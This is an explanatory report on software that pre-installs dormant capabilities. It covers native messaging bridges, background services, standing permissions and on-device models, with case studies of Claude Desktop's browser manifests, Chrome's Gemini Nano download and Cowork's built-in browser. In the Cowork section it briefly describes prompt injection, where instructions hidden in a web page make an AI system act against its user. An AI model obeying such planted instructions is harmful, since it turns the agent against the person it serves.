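# Consent and oversight for AI capabilities installed before anyone uses them

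## What a dormant capability is and how it is installed

A dormant capability is a means of access or action that software has installed and authorised on a device but nobody has used yet. A desktop application might leave a file that tells the browser which local program an extension may start, although the user has no such extension. Another might register a service that runs at every login, hold permission to use the microphone, or download an AI model of several gigabytes before anyone opens the feature that needs it. Pre-staging means installing or authorising a capability before the user asks for the feature. The techniques are older than current AI applications. Mozilla's *WebExtensions/Native Messaging*, a planning page from the maker of Firefox, names password managers as typical users of the link between a browser and a local program.

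A capability goes through four stages from installation to first use. It is *placed* once its files are on the device. It is *authorised* once a configuration file, a system setting or a click by the user permits those files to act. It is *activated* when the last missing part arrives and it becomes able to run. It is *used* when it runs. An activated capability that has never run is still dormant. The stages can happen months apart or all at once with a single click, and they do not always come in this order.

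A dormant capability can be triggered by an AI agent as well as by a person. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes a task from the user, plans the steps and carries them out with whatever tools it can reach, such as a browser, a file system or an email account. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) describes Claude Code, a command-line tool for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, in roughly these terms, as a tool that plans and works on a task until it is finished. A user who clicks a button to fill in a password chooses which capability to use and when. If the user instead asks an agent to sort out a refund, the agent makes those choices, and it may well start a local program over a link the user has never heard of.

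People disagree about how far along these stages a vendor may go without asking. One position is to prepare in advance. Google says that its Chrome browser may download models in the background so that features work immediately, according to The Daily Star's *Google explains why Chrome downloads 4 GB of AI models to devices*. The security researcher Alexander Hanff found a browser link on a Mac that Anthropic's Claude Desktop had installed without being asked, and he argues in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* that a vendor should ask first. Others would keep unused access to a minimum whether or not anyone agreed to it, because even an idle link adds to the attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to enter or misuse a system.

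### Native messaging

Native messaging lets a browser extension start a program on the computer and exchange messages with it. The extension is an add-on that runs inside the browser. The program, which browser makers call a native messaging host, runs outside the browser's sandbox.

Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained the sandbox when Google launched Chrome. Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome, Edge, Brave and several other browsers are built. A sandbox runs an application in a restricted environment, so that an attacker who manages to run code through the browser still cannot damage the system or read the user's files. A later Chromium design document describes how this works on Windows. The browser splits into several processes, and code from web pages runs in processes with almost no rights of their own. A more privileged process, the broker,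 supervises them. When page code needs something from the operating system, the broker checks the request against a policy and either carries it out or refuses it. Chromium applies its strictest settings to pages, and under those settings the confined process can open almost no existing files on the machine.

A native messaging host has none of these limits. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft explained in text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020) that the host runs with the full privileges of the user's account, so it can open windows, make network connections, and read or write any file that the user could. Designers of password managers want this because the program holds the encrypted store and the extension only fills in forms. Lawrence thought the arrangement considerably safer than older ones such as ActiveX, because a web page can reach the host only through the extension. But Lawrence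 warned that a carelessly written host could still open serious security holes.

The manifest joins the two halves. Suppose that an imaginary application, Example Assistant, wants an extension to be able to start its helper program on a Mac. The application writes a small file:

```
{
  "name": "com.example.assistant_bridge",
  "description": "Example Assistant browser helper",
  "path": "/Applications/Example Assistant.app/Contents/Helpers/bridge",
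  "type": "stdio",
  "allowed_origins": [
    "chrome-extension://abcdefghijklmnopabcdefghijklmnop/"
  ]
}
```

Google's *Native messaging*, the reference for developers of Chrome extensions, defines the five fields.

- `name` is the string by which an extension calls the host. On a Mac the file itself must carry the same name.
- `description` is a short label for human readers.
- `path` gives the location of the program that the browser will start.
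- `type` has only one possible value, `stdio`, which means that browser and program talk through standard input and output, the basic channels by which programs receive and send data.
- `allowed_origins` lists the extensions that may start the program, each by its identifier. Chrome accepts no wildcards here, so the vendor has to name every extension. Firefox has a field called `allowed_extensions` for the same purpose.

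The `allowed_origins` field grants the authorisation. None of the five fields records whether the user agreed to anything or limits what the program may do once it runs.

With the file in place and the extension installed, a first use goes like this:

1. The extension calls `runtime.connectNative` with the name `com.example.assistant_bridge`. The call works only if the extension has declared the `nativeMessaging` permission.
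2. Chrome looks for a manifest of that name. On macOS and Linux it searches fixed folders. On Windows it reads a key in the registry, the system's settings database, and the key holds the path to the manifest.
3. Chrome compares the extension's identifier with the list in the manifest. If the identifier is missing, Chrome refuses and returns an error.
4. Chrome starts the program as a separate process, with the user's privileges. It passes along the extension's identifier, so that a program with several permitted extensions can tell which one is calling.
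5. The two sides exchange messages as structured text, each preceded by its length. A message to the program may reach 64 MiB. A reply may reach only 1 MB, a cap that Google imposes mainly to protect Chrome from misbehaving programs.
6. The program keeps running until the connection closes. An extension can also send a single message without opening a connection, and then Chrome starts a fresh copy of the program each time.

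Messages travel both ways, so an AI application on the computer can also use the link to direct the extension, and through it the browser. According to Anthropic's documentation for its browser feature, quoted by That Privacy Guy, Claude shares the browser's login state and can reach any site where the user is already signed in. The manifest, the program and the permitted extensions together make up this link, or bridge.

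Writing the program and the manifest to disk completes both placement and authorisation. The browser shows no prompt because, as Mozilla explains, it reads and validates manifests but does not install or manage them. The operating system may ask for an administrator's approval, though on Windows it does so only when the installer registers the host for every account on the machine. Many developers register the host for a single user to avoid this request, according to text/plain. Microsoft's recommended security settings for organisations, however, make its Edge browser ignore any host that lacks the machine-wide registration.

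Installing the extension activates the capability, and Chrome warns the user at this point if the extension has the `nativeMessaging` permission. Google's *Permissions list* gives the warning as "Communicate with cooperating native applications". The warning does not name the program or mention the sandbox. Users would find it hard to infer that the extension will be able to reach a program already on their disk, and that this program has all of their own file access. In Firefox, an extension can also ask later. A discussion in Mozilla's bug tracker confirms that developers can declare native messaging as an optional permission, which the extension then requests in response to something the user does.

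The browser normally asks the user nothing further at first use. Mozilla's *Native messaging for a strictly-confined Firefox* describes the exception. Some Linux packages of Firefox confine the browser so tightly that it cannot find manifests or start outside programs. A separate system component, the portal, does both for the browser, and it asks the user once for each extension that tries to start a given program. It saves the answer, which the user can change only with a command-line tool. A prompt at first use is therefore technically feasible, but this one may not last, because the component that is to replace the portal has no prompt.

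The same document explains why the ordinary design has no prompt. The browser trusts a registered host because registration implies that the user at some point agreed to let an installer write to the user profile or a system folder. This is reasonable as a description of technical trust, since software with that write access could do a good deal of harm without any manifest. But it is a weak account of consent, because somebody who installs a chat application has agreed to let it write files and may have no idea that one of those files concerns the browser.

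Removing the extension deactivates the bridge but leaves the program and the manifest in place. Removing the application deletes the program, but the manifest is stored separately, in the browser's folder. The browser does not manage the manifest, so it stays unless the vendor's uninstaller deletes it. A leftover manifest points to a missing program, so calls fail until something puts a program back at that path.

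### Background services

A background service is a program that the operating system starts by itself, typically at login or boot. Apple's *Updating helper executables from earlier versions of macOS* describes the three kinds on macOS by example. A login item can open an application when the user logs in. A launch agent can supply an extra such as a menu bar icon. A launch daemon provides a persistent service and starts with the system, before any user logs in.

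Until macOS 13, installers could set up helper programs by copying configuration files into certain folders. Applications can now keep these programs inside their own bundle and register them with the system, after which they can launch "subject to user approval", according to Apple's *SMAppService*. The approval required depends on the kind of service. In *Getting Started with SMAppService*, Quinn “The Eskimo!”, an Apple support engineer, built a minimal application with a daemon and tried to register it. The attempt failed with an error, and macOS displayed a notification headed "Background Items Added" with the choices Allow and Don't Allow. The system loaded the daemon only after Quinn chose Allow and authenticated. For a login item, according to Nil Coalescing, a site for Apple developers, the user is notified that the application has added the item but is not asked to approve it.

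Apple says that when a user authorises a daemon, macOS also approves all the other helper programs in the same application, to spare the user repeated requests. Since macOS 26, according to Apple's *Manage login items and background tasks on Mac*, the system also asks whether an application's background tasks may continue if they stay active after the user quits it. Organisations that manage their employees' Macs can approve items in advance and suppress that prompt.

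A Chrome extension with the `background` permission makes Chrome start as soon as the user logs in to the computer and keep running after the last window closes. Google lists no warning for this permission.

Users can easily switch a service off on a Mac, since every application with such helpers has a switch in System Settings, but the record of consent outlasts the service. After Quinn “The Eskimo!” unregistered the test daemon, macOS still had the earlier Allow on record, so a second registration would take effect at once, with no new prompt. Clearing that record requires a command-line tool. On Apple Developer Forums (2022), a developer discussed the reason for keeping it, which is to preserve the user's intent, but disliked the design because someone who deletes an application would usually want to revoke the consent too. A user on Apple Community's *How to Remove Login Items for Uninstalled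 Apps?* reported that a deleted application's switch was still in System Settings, although none of the usual folders held anything belonging to the application. This report covers only one person's machine, but it is consistent with the design.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. In Chrome's list of extension permissions, `geolocation` requires a single warning at installation and then lets an extension read the computer's location without prompting the user each time. By contrast, `activeTab` gives temporary access to only the current tab, and only after the user does something such as clicking the extension's icon. Google's *Declare permissions* notes that declared permissions help to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension. An attacker who takes over an extension gains all its permissions, including those it never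 uses.

Operating systems also grant permissions that last in this way. macOS requires the user's approval before an application can use the microphone or control other programs through the accessibility functions. The application then keeps that permission, even through months of disuse, until the user withdraws it in System Settings.

Access tokens work for online accounts much as these grants work for the device. When a user connects an assistant to an email account, the email service shows its own consent page. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant sends with each request in place of a password. From then on the assistant can read mail whether or not the user is watching, and the service usually doesn't ask for consent again. Both kinds of permission authorise and activate a capability at the same time, and it stays dormant from the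 user's agreement until its first real use.

Deleting the application may remove its copy of the token, but does not by itself cancel the token with the email service. Unless the application sends the service a cancellation request, the token remains valid until it expires or the user revokes it in their online account settings. Few people would think to check those settings when deleting an application.

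### On-device models

An on-device model is an AI model that the user's own computer stores and runs. It is a large file of numbers that does nothing until software loads it, and it gives nobody access to anything by itself. The dormant capability is the ability to process text or other data on the machine.

Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome installs Gemini Nano, a small model in Google's Gemini family. The download is usually triggered when code, for instance on a web page, first calls one of Chrome's AI functions, such as summarising a text. Chrome then tests the speed of the graphics processor and picks a larger or smaller version of the model, or none if the hardware is too weak. The download continues if the user closes the tab, and if the user closes the browser, it resumes when the browser is reopened within 30 days. In a fresh user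 profile, just checking whether the model is available can trigger the download if Chrome's scam detection is on. Chrome also checks for new versions at startup and downloads each one in full in the background.

Chrome does not ask the user at any point in this sequence. The download does not always require a call from a web page, either. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* says that in May 2026 a researcher found Chrome downloading the file whether or not people used its AI features.

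A setting called On-device AI gives Chrome permission to install the models. Android Authority reports that turning it off removes the models and prevents new downloads, but if a user only deletes the files by hand, Chrome may download them again because the feature is still enabled. Chrome also deletes the model automatically when disk space runs low or when a user has not met the conditions for it for 30 days. The small add-on files that adapt the model to particular tasks can remain for up to 30 days after the model is deleted.

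### The four forms compared

| Form | Placed | Authorised | Activated | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native messaging bridge | An installer or application writes the program and manifest. No browser prompt. | The manifest lists the permitted extensions. No browser prompt. | The user installs a listed extension. Chrome shows a general warning. | The extension calls the program. Normally no prompt. |
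| Background service (macOS) | The helper arrives inside the application. No separate prompt. | The application registers the helper. macOS asks about a daemon and gives notice of a login item. | macOS makes the approved service ready to run. | The service starts at login, at boot or on demand. macOS 26 asks if it outlives the application. |
| Standing permission | The application contains the code and declarations that request access. No prompt. | The user agrees to a system prompt, an extension warning or an online consent page. | Same moment as authorisation. | The application exercises the permission. Normally no prompt. |
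| On-device model (Chrome) | Chrome downloads the file. No prompt. | The On-device AI setting allows it, before the download, unless the user switches it off. No prompt. | The download finishes. No prompt. | A web page, an extension or Chrome itself calls the model. Google describes no prompt. |

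## What Claude Desktop and Chrome installed in 2026

Alexander Hanff set off two public disputes over dormant capabilities in the spring of 2026. On 18 April he published an audit of the native messaging bridge that Anthropic's Claude Desktop had installed on his Macs. About two weeks later he reported that Chrome had installed an AI model of roughly 4 GB on a Mac without asking. In August Anthropic added a built-in browser to Claude Desktop. It was also on by default, but it starts without the user's logins and doesn't need a file in another company's browser.

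### Hanff's audit of Claude Desktop

Hanff was debugging his own native messaging program when he found a manifest from Anthropic in the folder where the Brave browser keeps its manifests. He had installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac application, but never a Claude browser extension. He then repeated the check on a second Mac. That Privacy Guy documents the second check command by command, and this is the main evidence in the case.

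The search found seven copies of the manifest, in the folders of Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. Their checksums matched, so the copies are identical. Each permits three extensions to start a helper program inside Claude Desktop. Hanff had installed none of these extensions. One is the Claude extension in the Chrome Web Store, and he does not identify the other two.

Hanff writes that four of the seven browsers, Edge, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera, were absent from the machine. But his listing of the main Applications folder shows that Chromium was missing too, leaving only Chrome and Brave. His command looked only in that folder, so it would have missed a browser kept elsewhere.

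The file dates indicate that Claude Desktop added the Chrome manifest to the second Mac on 20 December 2025 and those for the other six browsers on 19 January 2026, all in the same second. The Chrome manifest came two days after Anthropic announced that users could start a task in Claude Desktop and let it work in the browser, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Claude Desktop last rewrote all seven manifests late on 16 April, five hours after the timestamp on the helper program's signature, which would fit an update. These dates show that Claude Desktop had been running for months on a Mac that Malwarebytes describes as a clean machine, so the audit does not show what a first installation does.

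Claude Desktop also keeps a log, in which Hanff counted 31 entries for completed installations. Each entry covers a round of installation, not a single file. In the one round he reproduces in full, the application wrote all seven manifests within a second, just after it started.

Claude Desktop almost certainly wrote the files. Its log lists them, and the helper program carries Anthropic's signature. macOS also tags files with a code for the application that wrote them, and Hanff found the same code on the Brave and Edge manifests and on Claude Desktop's log.

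Some of his other claims are inferences. He writes that deleting the manifests is useless because Claude Desktop restores them at every launch. The log and the file dates fit this, and a routine that has written the same files 31 times would presumably replace a missing one. But none of the audit's nine steps tested the claim by deleting a manifest, restarting the application and checking whether the file returned.

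He bases his account of what the bridge can do on the documentation for Claude Code, although he stresses that Claude Code has a separate bridge with its own manifest. He did not run the Claude Desktop bridge or observe any data passing through it. He is probably still right about what it can do, because Anthropic's setup page for the extension, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, says that a task started in Claude Desktop can click, type and fill in forms in the user's own Chrome.

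The same goes for his point about unsupported browsers. He quotes the Claude Code documentation, which listed Chrome and Edge as supported and excluded Brave, Arc and the rest. The setup page is the better source because it covers the extension itself. As of November 2026, it excludes every Chromium-based browser except Google Chrome. By that standard, six of the seven manifests were for browsers in which Anthropic does not support the extension.

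Hanff's use of the word "spyware" has the least support. Spyware normally means software that monitors people and sends the information to someone else. Hanff accepts that the helper was doing nothing on his machine, and his fuller phrase is "pre-installed spyware capability".

### How others read the finding

In an email to the technology site The Register, Noah Kenney, a security researcher at the firm Digital 520, confirmed the finding but rejected that word, according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026). Gadget Review's *Claude Desktop Is Messing with Your Settings* adds that Kenney called the technical claims reproducible and considered the regulatory risk in the EU credible.

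The security company Malwarebytes took much the same view on 22 April. Its researcher Pieter Arntz thought it unfair to call the bridge "spyware", because it can do nothing until a matching extension is installed. Arntz still objected that the manifest enlarged the attack surface of every machine that received it, and did not accept that wanting the feature to work in many browsers excused installing it silently. By then, users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn had reported the same files. Nearly all of these checks were done on Macs, and Arntz could not say what Claude Desktop does on Windows or Linux. Anthropic had not published a technical description of the data that the link carries.

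The security firm Trail of Bits describes the same manifest and helper program in a troubleshooting guide for developers. It traces them to Claude Cowork, the part of Claude Desktop that lets a user hand over a whole task. Claude Desktop and Claude Code each register a program with Chrome, and the two programs use different kinds of connection and conflict with each other. Browser automation may therefore fail for someone who uses both, because of a file they have never heard of.

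### What Anthropic said and changed

Anthropic gave no public answer in April. Malwarebytes looked for a rebuttal, found none and wrote to the company. eWeek reported on 27 April that Anthropic had still not responded. Anthropic had not answered Hanff's messages either, so he sent a formal demand, printed in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*. He gave the company 72 hours to release an update that would remove the manifests and write them again only once the user had installed the extension. He later complained to the data protection regulator in Malta.

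The Chinese security company Antiy wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had since changed the software, but this is harder to establish. Antiy's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* mentions an "authorization switch" in one place and a pop-up in another, and gives no version number or date for either. The English text is an AI translation, so the two terms may well describe one feature. Antiy adds that the underlying permissions did not change.

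Anthropic does not confirm the change in its documentation. In its release notes for Claude Desktop from 5 to 23 June, Anthropic (2026) does not mention the manifest or a request for consent to it. The closest match is on the extension's setup page, where Anthropic describes a switch in Claude Desktop's settings that connects the application to the extension. Users who turn it on must still enable the connection in each conversation.

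This may be the switch that Antiy had in mind. It lets users control whether Claude uses their browser, but it may not control whether the manifest is on the disk, and the page does not mention the manifest. Anyone with a Mac and a current copy of Claude Desktop could find out by turning the switch off, deleting the files, restarting the application and running Hanff's first command again.

The setup page explains why the extension asks for the `nativeMessaging` permission, but the explanation is out of date. As of November 2026, the page says the permission will let the extension work with Claude Desktop and Claude Code "once we enable that capability", but Anthropic had launched both integrations eleven months earlier.

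Organisations have a firmer way to refuse. Anthropic says owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can stop Claude Desktop from working through the extension by switching the extension off for everyone or changing one setting in their configuration. Again, it doesn't say whether this keeps the manifest off employees' machines.

Anthropic could have done this differently, as Claude Code shows. Anthropic says Claude Code writes its manifest the first time a user enables the Chrome integration, and the documentation gives the file's location. One small drawback is that Chrome may not detect the new file until the user restarts the browser, which writing the manifest weeks in advance avoids.

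### The browser inside Claude Cowork

In August 2026 Anthropic built a browser into Claude Cowork. When a task involves a website, the browser opens in a side panel, and Claude reads pages, clicks and types there while the user watches or does something else. Anthropic's reason, given in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, is that many web tasks need a browser but not the user's own. For example, someone who wants Claude to get a month's invoices from a supplier's website does not have to give it access to their whole browsing session.

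The new browser was on by default for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans and for Team accounts. At launch, Anthropic let each Enterprise organisation decide whether to turn it on, although *Claude now has its own browser* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was on by default for them too. By November Anthropic had changed this policy, and it now tells Enterprise owners that the browser is on unless they have turned it off. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, the browser stays off until an owner turns it on.

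The built-in browser starts with none of the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords. The user can sign in to sites there by hand or import cookies, small files that let a website recognise a visitor who has already signed in. According to the August version of Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, banking, email and single sign-on sites were left out of the import unless the user ticked them. According to the November version, every site is ticked by default, and these sensitive sites are labelled and listed first.

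The user still has to click a button and confirm, so this remains a choice. But someone who hastily accepted the list as it stood in August kept Claude from accessing their bank, while doing the same in November gives Claude access. The new default is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice on the same page, which strongly discourages using the browser for financial accounts or medical information.

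Once a login is in the built-in browser, Claude can use it in later Cowork sessions on that computer, so the login is effectively a standing permission. During use, Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time, Anthropic blocks sites it considers high-risk, and automated checks compare each action with the user's request. Anthropic says these measures reduce but do not remove the risk of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page make an AI system act against its user.

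Users who already have the Chrome extension keep it as their default. Everyone else gets the built-in browser, so they now have much less need for the bridge that Hanff found. They also had the most reason to be surprised by it. Anthropic's pages about the new browser do not mention whether Claude Desktop still writes the manifests for users without the extension.

### Chrome's 4 GB model

Chrome stores Gemini Nano in a file named `weights.bin`, in the `OptGuideOnDeviceModel` folder. People had been posting about the file in community forums for more than a year, many of them Windows users who noticed their disks filling up. Hanff reported a case in which nobody had interacted with the browser.

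In *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, That Privacy Guy explains that he created a new Chrome profile on 23 April 2026 for an automated privacy check of 100 websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes and went on to the next. No person typed or clicked anything in that profile. Six days later, during a routine clean-up, he noticed 4 GB of model files in it.

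He reconstructed the installation from a macOS log of the files that programs create, change and delete. Chrome created the folder on 24 April at 16:38:54. At 16:47:22 it began to unpack the model, together with a security update and another routine data file. At 16:53:22 it moved the model to its final location and registered four smaller models that accompany it. The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds.

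Chrome's own records for the profile are consistent with this. They show the same version number, a measurement of the computer's graphics memory and one attempt to validate the model. Hanff takes the validation attempt to mean that Chrome had already run the model by itself.

Chrome can install the model without the user doing anything, but it is less clear what triggered the download in this case. Hanff attributes it to an internal setting, `OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload`, which was active in the profile. But his program was opening other people's websites, and a web page can also trigger the download. Testing an untouched profile that visited no websites would have distinguished between the two explanations.

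Hanff also found that the setting that controls the download determines whether Chrome displays its page for on-device AI. If one setting controls both, they become available together, and a user could in principle reach the page before installation begins, though without any notice that there was something to refuse. Hanff therefore slightly overstates the problem when he concludes that installation begins before the user has any means of refusing.

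Attempts to repeat Hanff's finding on other machines had mixed results. An Engadget reporter found the file on a Mac, where Hanff had said it would be, and agreed that Chrome never asks about it (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). The German technology site heise did not find the file. Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome’s silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) describes a download that starts once Chrome judges the hardware good enough. Some variation is expected, because of this hardware check and because Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low. The file's absence from one computer is therefore not evidence against Hanff's account of his own, though it does count against the idea that every Chrome user has the model.

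Nobody outside Google knows how many devices receive the model. Hanff assumes three figures, from 100 million to one billion, and calculates that delivering the model once to each device would emit between 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The calculation uses 0.06 kg per download, so the tenfold range comes entirely from the assumed number of devices. The multiplication is correct, but the totals are illustrations rather than measurements.

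Unlike Anthropic, Google responded. It told Engadget in a statement that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model supports scam detection and features for developers without sending the user's data to the cloud. Google had begun introducing the On-device AI switch in February 2026. According to That Privacy Guy, Parisa Tabriz, who leads Chrome at Google, pointed out that users could opt out. Hanff replied that an opt-out is not consent, and reported that Google had removed a privacy claim from the description beside the switch. By August, Google had also rewritten its help page on the subject.

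Google's statement is a fair defence of on-device processing, but the privacy benefit it describes does not extend to the AI feature that people are most likely to notice, the "AI Mode" button in Chrome 147's address bar. According to That Privacy Guy, the button sends every query to Google's servers, while the local model is used for less prominent features such as help with writing in text boxes. Users who know that there is an AI model on their disk might assume that the button uses it.

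### The three cases compared

| | Claude Desktop bridge | Cowork's built-in browser | Gemini Nano in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Seven files of a few hundred bytes each, plus a helper program inside the application | Part of Claude Desktop, with nothing extra to install | About 4 GB |
| Software altered | The configuration folders of seven browsers, none of them Anthropic's | Anthropic's own application | Google's own browser |
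| Disclosure | An entry in a log file; no prompt, and no mention on the extension's setup page | A public announcement, help pages and a visible panel at first use | Developer documentation, a help page and a setting; no prompt |
| Removal | Deleted files reportedly return at the next launch | Users can prefer Chrome; organisations can switch the browser off | One switch deletes the model and stops further downloads |
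| Activation | The user installs a permitted extension | None needed after the rollout; a task involving a website opens the browser | The download finishes |

Both the bridge and the model were installed without a prompt, and in both cases a user who deletes the files by hand may later find them restored. In other respects the two are less alike than Hanff claims in That Privacy Guy, where he presents them as the same pattern, point for point.

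A capability's size matters for disk space, emissions and people on limited data plans, but it doesn't indicate how much access the capability gives. The manifest is small enough to fit in a text message, yet it can give access to all of the user's files, which the 4 GB model cannot do.

Google changed its own product, which people expect a browser maker to do, even if they do not expect the change to take up 4 GB. Anthropic wrote to other companies' folders, which is not improper in itself because native messaging requires it of every vendor, including makers of password managers. It is much harder to justify when the browser is not installed or the vendor does not support its extension there.

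The model is the easiest of the three to remove, because one switch now does it. eWeek's only suggestion for removing the bridge was to uninstall Claude Desktop and use Claude on the web. The built-in browser is harder to remove than the model but easier than the bridge. Selecting Chrome as the preferred browser does not disable it. If Chrome is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the built-in browser, unless the user asked for Chrome by name.

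Unlike Chrome's model, the bridge stays inactive until the user installs an extension, and Chrome then displays a warning, though a vague one. The model is ready as soon as the download ends, with no later step at which Chrome could ask for consent. The built-in browser also needs no further installation, but a permission request appears for each new site when Claude is about to act, and the user can see the site in the side panel.

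## The case for installing ahead of need

The litigation-intelligence company Darrow defended the design of Claude Desktop's bridge against the spyware accusations of April 2026. It argued that lawyers should distinguish infrastructure that could enable a feature from conduct that invades someone's privacy, and it classed the manifest, a configuration file, as infrastructure, calling it "pre-staged plumbing". The file doesn't collect or send anything while the user has no matching extension. Darrow argued that a privacy claim needs evidence that somebody accessed or transmitted data, and that the presence of a configuration file on a disk doesn't show this.

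The technical premise is sound, because Chrome starts the helper program only when a permitted extension calls it. Hanff concedes in That Privacy Guy that "At rest, the bridge does nothing."

Darrow also relies on installing the extension being a choice, since the user has to find it in the store, click to install it and accept Chrome's warning. Hanff agrees that this click matters, calling it "already the consent event", but wants Anthropic to write the manifest only afterwards. So they disagree about whether a vendor may prepare the desktop half before the click. Darrow would say that the preparation changes nothing for people who never install the extension, and that those who do install it get the same working link whether the manifest arrived a month before the click or a second after. Asking about the manifest separately would add another prompt, and people who see too many prompts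 may stop reading them.

The argument is weaker when someone other than the user makes the choice. Hanff points out that an employer can push an extension to staff computers by policy. Darrow also reassures readers that the extension cannot roam through the operating system. That is true of the extension, but Darrow omits the program it starts, which can access every file the user can.

Darrow advises companies that install native messaging components to tell users what the components do, when they activate, what data they can reach and how to disable them. It does not defend Claude Desktop's failure to give users any of this information when it wrote the manifests.

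### Whether other applications do the same

According to Darrow, this kind of preparation is common in password managers, productivity tools, developer utilities and meeting assistants. Darrow names no products, but the browser makers' documentation gives the claim some support. Google tells Windows developers that the application's installer must create the registry key that points to the manifest. Eric Lawrence writes in text/plain that a downloaded installer typically sets up the host. He also lists five Microsoft features that use native messaging, including an extension for SharePoint and OneDrive.

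Microsoft's guide for Edge developers describes two ways to distribute the halves. A vendor can package the extension and the host together, or publish the extension in the store and have it prompt the user to install the host. Claude Desktop did not quite follow either method, because it installed the host without the extension, which the user may never want. A joint package installs both at once.

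Password managers are a better comparison, and 1Password is the closest precedent. In *App pollutes Application Support with folders*, the user jhns complained that installing or updating the Mac application created folders for browsers that were not on the machine. In *Auto-generated Application Support folders*, metalleg reported the same behaviour in a later version and attributed it to a script that runs at launch. A 1Password moderator confirmed that the application creates files for every browser it supports because it needs them to communicate with its extension in each one. 1Password also keeps a similar log. In *Sandboxed application can't communicate with browser extension*, malcolmredheron posted an entry from April 2022 that reads "Successfully installed all native messaging manifests."

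Anthropic was therefore not the first to write manifests for absent browsers. But jhns could not remember any other application that created folders for them in advance, and two other password managers wait for the user. Bitwarden creates its manifests when the user turns on browser integration in the desktop application, and deletes them when the user turns it off. KeePassXC leaves browser integration off by default, according to Linux Kamarada (2025). Users who turn it on then select the browsers where they have installed the extension, as KeePassXC's *Browser Plugin* explains.

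| Application | When it registers the host | In which browsers | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Mac | At installation, update or launch, according to users | All supported browsers, installed or not | Connection settings in the application and the extension |
| Bitwarden | When the user enables browser integration | Various browsers | A checkbox, then a permission request from the extension |
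| KeePassXC | When the user enables browser integration | Those the user selects | A checkbox for each browser, then a connection dialog |
| Claude Code | When the user first enables the Chrome integration | Chrome, Edge and other Chromium-based browsers | A dialog introducing the integration |
| Claude Desktop | At launch, according to its log | Seven browsers, installed or not | An entry in a log file |

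Desktop applications commonly register native messaging hosts, but these examples do not show that they usually do so before the user wants the connection. Three password managers are a small sample, and they do not all behave the same way. Darrow's other categories may well contain more applications that behave like 1Password, but someone would have to check them.

The comparison is also limited because people who install Claude Desktop may only want to chat, and so may not expect a link to the browser. Few password manager users will be surprised by one, since filling in passwords on websites is a large part of what the software is for.

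1Password is also more careful about browsers it does not support. Users must add those themselves, and 1Password warns them to check that they trust both the browser and its developer, because the browser will have full access to their saved information while the application is unlocked. At the time of Hanff's audit, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code still excluded Brave, Arc and most other Chromium-based browsers, yet Claude Desktop wrote manifests for several of them with no such warning.

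### Connecting an application to a browser in three ways

Suppose someone has the imaginary Example Assistant on a Mac and wants it to fill in a form in Chrome. The application includes the helper program, as Claude Desktop does, but the extension is not yet installed. The application can register the host during its own installation, when the user turns the feature on, or when the extension prompts for it.

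| | At app installation | When the user turns the feature on | When the extension prompts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user wants the feature | The application writes the manifest | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| First step | The user installs the extension and accepts Chrome's warning | The user ticks a box in the application, which writes the manifest | The user installs the extension and accepts Chrome's warning |
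| Second step | The extension connects | The user installs the extension and accepts Chrome's warning | The extension finds no host and asks the user to approve the link in the application |
| Third step | None | The extension connects, perhaps after a browser restart | The user approves, and the application writes the manifest |
| Fourth step | None | None | The extension connects, perhaps after a browser restart |
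| Decisions by the user | One | Two | Two |

In this example, pre-staging saves the user one decision and possibly a restart. Darrow describes a larger saving, in which preparation spares the user a second installation of a native application. That would be true for someone who started with the extension and had no desktop application, or whose application lacked the helper program. Claude Desktop's users already had the application and the helper program on their disks and lacked only the manifest.

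The failed first attempt is a nuisance, however. An extension that calls an unregistered host gets the error "Specified native messaging host not found", which most people would not know how to fix. Firefox users may also have to restart the browser before it reads a new manifest, according to KeePassXC's *Troubleshooting guide*, and Claude Code users sometimes have to restart Chrome for the same reason.

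KeePassXC also shows how long an opt-in setup can be. Its manual lists seven steps after the extension is installed. Writing the manifests in advance would remove the first three (opening the settings, finding the browser section and selecting the browsers). It would probably remove the restart as well. The user would still have to unlock the password database, click the extension's icon, press Connect and name the connection.

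Setup can also fail in ways that the manuals do not cover. *Bitwarden and browser integration is not enabled* describes a Mac on which the manifest and its folder were both missing. Creating the folder and reinstalling the extension did not help, and the connection worked only after the user copied the manifest from another machine. Registering in advance does not guarantee a connection either. On NixOS, a Linux system, malcolmredheron's log reported that 1Password had installed all its manifests, but the Chrome extension still reported that it could not find the host.

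Claude Code avoids much of the inconvenience by asking when a task needs the browser. If it does not detect the extension, it shows a prompt titled "Claude wants to use your browser", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*. If the user agrees, Claude Code opens the extension's installation page, waits, then connects the extension and resumes the task in the same session. The user can also continue without the browser or tell Claude Code not to ask again, and it asks at most once per session. This takes more clicks than a link prepared in advance, but the user sees the request when the reason is obvious.

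The browser inside Claude Cowork requires no setup for tasks that do not need the user's own browser. Anthropic advertised it as "No extension, no setup".

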